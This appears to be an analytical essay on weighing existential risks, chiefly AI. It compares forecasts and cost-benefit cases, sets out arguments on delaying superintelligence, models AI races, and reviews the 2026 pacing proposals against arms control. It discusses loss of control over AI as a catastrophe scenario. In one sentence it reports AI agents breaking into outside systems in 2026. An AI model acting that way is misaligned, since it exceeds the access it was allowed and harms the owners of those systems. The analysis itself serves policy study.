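Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback comes slowly and good short-term substitutes are hard to find. Even waiting until 2100 would barely help, because extinction would leave nobody to score the forecasts and survival would hardly distinguish between them. Someone who gives AI extinction a 3% chance gives survival 97%, and someone who gives extinction 0.38% gives survival 99.62%, so survival would favour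 the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.03.

I think the numbers are still useful, though some people conclude from all this that they are worthless. Anyone who refuses to give a probability still has to decide whether the danger deserves any money or attention, and that decision assumes something about how likely the danger is. Stating the number at least lets others see where they disagree.

### If we trust only the ranking

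People who gave a high estimate for one danger in the tournament tended to give high estimates for the others too. This suggests that part of each answer reflects a general belief about how fragile the world is. If someone exaggerates every risk tenfold, the ratios between them don't change, so the ratios may be more reliable than the probabilities:

| Source and outcome | AI compared with nuclear war | Engineered pandemics compared with nuclear war |
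|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe | 100 times as likely | 33 times as likely |
| Experts, extinction | 5.5 times as likely | 1.8 times as likely |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 5.1 times as likely | About one-seventh as likely |

The experts' and superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk differed by a factor of more than seven for both AI and nuclear war, but the two groups almost agreed on the ratio between the two risks. AI ranks first in every row. The order of pandemics and nuclear war is much less certain because it depends on who is asked. The experts' ratios also combine answers from different panels.

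Comparing ratios cancels out general pessimism, but not a bias that affects only the AI estimates. The ratios will overstate the relative risk from AI if the lack of precedent inflates the AI estimates more than the others, or if worried people are overrepresented among AI experts. However, AI has progressed faster than forecasters expected, which is a reason to think the AI estimates are too low.

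Ranking AI as the most likely cause of extinction also doesn't show whether its risk is 10% or 0.4%, or how high the risk is over the next ten years. The superforecasters put the chance that AI would cause extinction at 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. More than 90% of their AI risk fell after 2050, and that timing depends on forecasts of AI progress that have so far proved too slow.

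## What a short time scale justifies

Ranking the dangers by probability shows which one matters most, but which one people should tackle first also depends on urgency. A danger is urgent if people will be able to do less about it later.

### When the smaller risk should come first

Suppose one danger has a 2% chance of ending humanity, all of it within the next ten years, and another has a 3% chance spread evenly over the next century. Only about 0.3 percentage points of the second risk fall in the first decade. Suppose also that people can work on only one danger per decade, and that the work immediately halves that danger's remaining risk.

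| Order of work | Remaining from the 2% risk | Remaining from the 3% risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No work on either | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 3% risk first | 2% | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| 2% risk first, then the 3% risk | 1% | 1.65% | 2.65% |

People should work on the 2% risk first, because leaving it for ten years gives up a full percentage point of risk reduction, while leaving the 3% risk that long gives up only about 0.15 points. If they could only ever work on one danger, they should choose the 3% risk, because halving it reduces the total risk more.

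Urgency doesn't justify starting work that is too slow to help. If the work took 15 years to have any effect, starting with the 2% risk would achieve nothing. The last good chance to act can also come long before the disaster, as it probably would with mirror life.

### The case from people now alive

Urgency doesn't measure how much prevention is worth. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the same cost-benefit test that American agencies use for road safety. They argue that governments should spend far more on prevention even if future generations, a common justification for such spending, don't count at all.

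The calculation starts with Ord's estimates for the next century: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a 17% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people, or 1.85% per decade at a constant rate. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

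Shulman and Thornley then propose a package costing less than $400 billion over the decade. The package includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, taking missiles off hair-trigger alert and research on AI safety. If it lowered the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, it would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, of which about $517 billion comes from saving Americans already alive.

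The 0.1-point figure is the weak part of the argument. Shulman and Thornley support it only by saying that the package would plausibly prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand worlds like ours. The package would still break even at about 0.06 points, and they think 0.5 is more realistic.

About 94% of the spending they itemise is for pandemic defence, which they can also justify without forecasting anything unprecedented. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures cost. No comparable past disaster supports the AI spending, but it is cheap. At the same values, $10 billion for AI safety is worth spending if it lowers the decade's risk by about 1 in 65,000.

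This test also limits spending. The United States alone should not pay $1 trillion to reduce the risk by 0.1 points, although a group of countries might. Shulman and Thornley see this limit as an advantage. A policy that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad could justify cutting pensions to build sealed underground colonies, and no democracy would keep such a policy for long.

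### Thorstad's objection

Some philosophers claim that lowering extinction risk is astronomically valuable because it could save everyone who might ever live. Thorstad (2022) argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that a high risk does not strengthen this claim and often weakens it.

In the simplest version of Thorstad's model, every century of human life has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. Suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave the risk in later centuries unchanged.

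1. The chance of surviving this century rises from 1 − r to 1 − (1 − f)r, a gain of fr.
2. If humanity survives, it gets this century, then a 1 − r chance of the next one, a (1 − r)² chance of the one after that, and so on. The total, v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + …, comes to v/r.
3. The cut is therefore worth fr × v/r, which equals fv.

The risk cancels out, so the same proportional cut has the same value whether r is high or low. If r is 20%, a 10% cut raises the chance of survival by 2 points and protects a future worth five centuries on average. If r is 2%, the same cut adds only 0.2 points but protects 50 centuries. Either way, the cut is worth a tenth of a century. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth only one century, because the risk of extinction is just as high in the next.

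Assuming that life keeps getting better raises the value of cutting risk, but it does so least for pessimists, who think r is high. If the second century from now is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much and so on, a 10% cut is worth half a century when r is 20% and 50 centuries when r is 0.2%.

One century of human life is still worth a great deal. In *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the argument, Thorstad accepts that lowering the risk may be valuable, though not astronomically so. The objection also doesn't affect Shulman and Thornley's case, which never relied on the value of later centuries.

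### Whether the time of perils would end

To get an astronomical value while believing that the risk is high now, advocates need it to fall soon and stay low. Thorstad extends the model to cover such a "time of perils". Here is the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%:

| Risk per century afterwards | Perils end after 1 century | After 2 centuries | After 10 centuries | After 50 centuries |
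|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |

The argument therefore works only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is tiny. Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting this. Settling other planets would protect people mainly from natural dangers, and Ord puts the risk from those at only 1 in 10,000 per century. Greater wisdom or unity might help, but China and India each have about a sixth of the world's population, so if either started caring about everyone on Earth, it would have only about six times as many people to protect. Even the United States would have only about 25 times as many. Both increases are much smaller than the argument requires.

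Advocates can partly answer this, because they only need to give the time of perils some probability. If there is a 10% chance that the danger falls to 0.1% after this century, and otherwise it never falls, the cut is worth about 2.1 centuries. That is 21 times its value if the danger certainly continues, but it is hardly astronomical.

Thorstad sets aside the most relevant possibility, that AI could end the time of perils. An aligned superintelligence might detect new pathogens, verify treaties and stop anyone from building an unaligned rival. But a risk of 0.1% per century means that humanity would last 100,000 years on average, so the protection would have to last longer than any institution has. It would also probably require the worldwide surveillance that Bostrom discussed, with its risk of permanent tyranny. Alignment alone would not be enough, because an AI aligned with one government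 might protect only that government.

### What a year's delay gains and costs

If an aligned superintelligence would remove most other dangers, postponing it leaves people exposed to them for longer. But a delay also gives researchers more time to solve alignment. A year's delay lowers the total risk if it reduces the risk from AI by more than the other dangers add during that year.

Ord's figures give a rough threshold. Subtracting his 1 in 10 for AI from his total of 1 in 6 leaves 6.7 percentage points for everything else, or about 0.07 points a year if spread evenly over the century. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and that alignment would take about 50 years to solve, so each year of research removes about 1 point. That is 15 times the threshold. Even if all the other risk fell within the next ten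 years, it would add 0.67 points a year, still less than the 1 point removed by research.

So delay looks clearly worthwhile if McAleese's guess is anywhere near right, but it is only a guess. If the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament are right, delay would make hardly any difference. Their estimates imply about a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and a 0.62% chance from everything else. If 50 years of research would steadily remove the AI risk, each year of delay would remove about 0.008 percentage points of it, and the other dangers would add almost exactly as much.

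Synthetic biology and other new technologies could eventually let almost anyone cause mass destruction, and humans may not be competent or trustworthy enough to handle them alone. The case for hurrying to build AI is that it might arrive in time to help, whereas moral enhancement probably would not. Using Ord's figures, McAleese estimates the combined risk from these other technologies at about 8% over the century. If superintelligence came first and went well, people might avoid most of that risk.

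But hurrying leaves less time for alignment. If each year lost adds 1 point of AI risk, bringing superintelligence forward by ten years would add 10 points and avoid at most 8 points of other risk. McAleese prefers to slow the dangerous technologies and speed up the protective ones, which would change the order in which they arrive without rushing AI. This is a better plan if governments can manage it, but it needs the same cooperation that advocates of hurrying assume humans can't achieve.

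### Bostrom on launching sooner

The calculation changes if we count the lives of people who already exist instead of existential risk, as Bostrom (2026) does in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die unless medicine improves enormously.

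Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine might keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

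This comparison is between launching now and never launching. When Bostrom lets safety improve over time in his model, the best delay is usually no more than a few years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. A long wait is unnecessary if safety improves very quickly, and it reduces the risk too little to be worthwhile if progress is very slow. The best delay is longer for people who care less about the distant future and shorter for those who expect life to be much better after launch. In many of the cases he models, Bostrom favours developing the necessary capability quickly, then pausing briefly before full deployment.

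These results depend heavily on how many people would die while waiting. A life expectancy of 40 years at a constant death rate, which Bostrom assumes, means that 2.5% of people die each year. The actual rate is about 0.8%, though it would rise as the people now alive grew older. Here is how much a year's delay would have to achieve if the AI risk starts at 10%:

| What we count | Cost of waiting a year | Cut in AI risk needed to justify it |
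|---|---|---|
| Existential risk from continuing dangers only, such as war and asteroids | 0.003 points | 0.003 points |
| All other existential risk, on Ord's figures | 0.07 points | About 0.07 points |
| Lives of existing people, at today's death rate | 0.8% of people | About 0.7 points |
| Lives of existing people, at the rate Bostrom's assumptions imply | 2.5% of people | About 2.3 points |

McAleese's guess of 1 point would justify waiting in every row except the last. People who agree about the technology could therefore disagree about delay because they count different losses or assume different death rates.

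Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The surgery analogy also leaves out consent. A patient chooses a risk to their own life, but whoever launched a superintelligence would be choosing for 8 billion people, including children with most of their lives ahead of them. A note introducing Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online says that the paper leaves out important factors, including the aim of minimising existential risk. In 2003, Bostrom argued that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower that risk and future people count.

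### How belief in short timelines can speed up a race

These calculations treat humanity as one decision-maker, but companies and governments compete. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals who could each deploy a superhuman AI. Whoever deploys first takes the whole prize if the AI is safe, but both suffer the same catastrophe if it is unsafe.

Suppose the AI has a 60% chance of being safe, the prize is worth 100 and deploying costs 10. The average outcomes for one rival are:

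| Choice | Catastrophe costs each side 200 | Catastrophe costs each side 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | −30 | −750 |
| Let the other side deploy first | −80 | −800 |
| Advantage of going first | 50 | 50 |

Making the catastrophe ten times worse doesn't change the advantage of going first, because each side suffers the catastrophe whoever causes it. Tan calls such conditions a "suicide region", in which both rivals race although each expects to lose. Nuclear deterrence differs because a country that doesn't attack can expect to survive, so a more terrible war is a stronger reason to wait.

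Worry about safety can even make the race worse. If one side thinks its rival's AI would have only a 50% chance of being safe, that side's advantage from going first rises to 70 in the first column and 250 in the second. The people most afraid of a catastrophe may race hardest if they trust themselves more than their rivals.

Tan's model has no separate term for belief in short timelines, but it suggests how that belief could do harm. A developer that is sure its rivals are ten years behind can take its time over safety, but if it comes to believe, even wrongly, that they are one year behind, it has to worry about being beaten. Racing also leaves less time for research. If the chance of a safe AI after t years of work is 1 − e^(−0.1t), cutting the work from ten years to three lowers that chance from 63% to 26%.

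The model assumes that if one side holds back, the other will deploy anyway. If both held back, each would get 0, which is better than any outcome in the table. Tan cites a 2025 RAND model in which mutual restraint can be stable before a race begins, if the harm from misalignment is greater than the advantage of going first. Much therefore depends on whether the race has already started.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence. They think Americans, especially in the technology industry, have done most to spread the story of a race, and that the story could push China into a real one. Their evidence is China's public statements and behaviour, which might not reveal a secret programme.

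They warn that the United States could lose such a race, or that the race could start a war. A government that thought its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might attack data centres or react more dangerously in a crisis over Taiwan. They also warn that both sides could neglect safety and humanity could lose control of AI.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race because a healthy lead would give it time to spend on alignment. That could work if the leader paused to use that time. Rendall and colleagues reply that the American government has shown little interest in pausing, and that China might not passively let the lead grow.

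Tan also predicts that a limited disaster would not slow the race, since it wouldn't change who wins the prize. The events of 2026 are some evidence against this. After AI agents broke into outside systems that summer, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training, and the heads of several rival companies supported Amodei's call in September for a slowdown. However, neither company stopped, and supporting a slowdown is much easier than carrying one out.

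### The 2026 proposals and arms control

Three American proposals from 2026 are meant to change these incentives. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to ask the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei proposed laws requiring risk assessments and outside testing, with evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

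The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes much further. According to Reason magazine, it would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. It has not become law.

Nuclear and biological arms control give some idea of the difficulties:

| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Advanced AI |
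|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors can check | Missiles, aircraft and fissile material | Very little under the present treaty | Large data centres, but AI abilities only roughly |
| Who has to comply | Nine armed states, and any others that might build a bomb | Every government, and eventually many laboratories | A few leading developers now, perhaps many more later |
| Commercial value of what the rules restrict | Low | Low for weapons, high for the related research | Very high |

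**Verification.** Inspectors under New START could count missiles. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI in the same way, and that estimates of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. A ban on "precursor" traits would depend on such estimates. Nobody checked whether the Soviet Union was keeping to the treaty banning biological weapons, and it ran a secret programme to develop them. The difficulty of verification is a good argument for the tools that the July letter asks for, although having the tools would not oblige any country to use them.

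Even good verification could backfire near the end of a race. Tan expects it to calm rivals while both are far from success, but a country that sees its rival about to win might rush to deploy an unsafe system. Promising the loser a share of the benefits would reduce that temptation. In the example where a catastrophe is a loss of 200, the share would have to be about 47% for rivals to wait as long as is best for them jointly.

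**Number of actors.** Amodei's plan takes advantage of the small number of frontier developers. A government can put evaluators inside a few companies much more easily than inside every biology laboratory. But a 2020 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues found 72 projects in 37 countries working on general AI, and better algorithms will probably eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Controls on the largest developers can therefore provide more time, but probably won't provide permanent safety.

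**Commercial value.** Governments could dismantle thousands of warheads without giving up anything people wanted to buy. A ban on superintelligence would mean giving up possible cures and profits, so companies and voters have more reason to resist it. Amodei's short waits would mean giving up far less. At McAleese's rate of 1 point a year, each wait would remove 0.16 to 0.25 points of AI risk and, on Ord's figures, add less than 0.02 points of risk from the other dangers. The gain might be larger, because safety research is more useful when researchers can study a system close to the one they are worried about.

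A national law would not bind foreign developers, so if a foreign rival were four months behind, waiting 90 days would use up three-quarters of the lead. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had a different objection, calling the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Amodei's company could benefit from rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet, but that doesn't show the rules are bad.

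Countries could also share safety research without waiting for a treaty. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation, because neither side wanted the other to lose control of its arsenal. Rendall and colleagues think the same reasoning applies to alignment. But *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* warns that spreading safety techniques might not always lower existential risk, because selfish actors may be willing to take bigger gambles than are rational for humanity as a whole.
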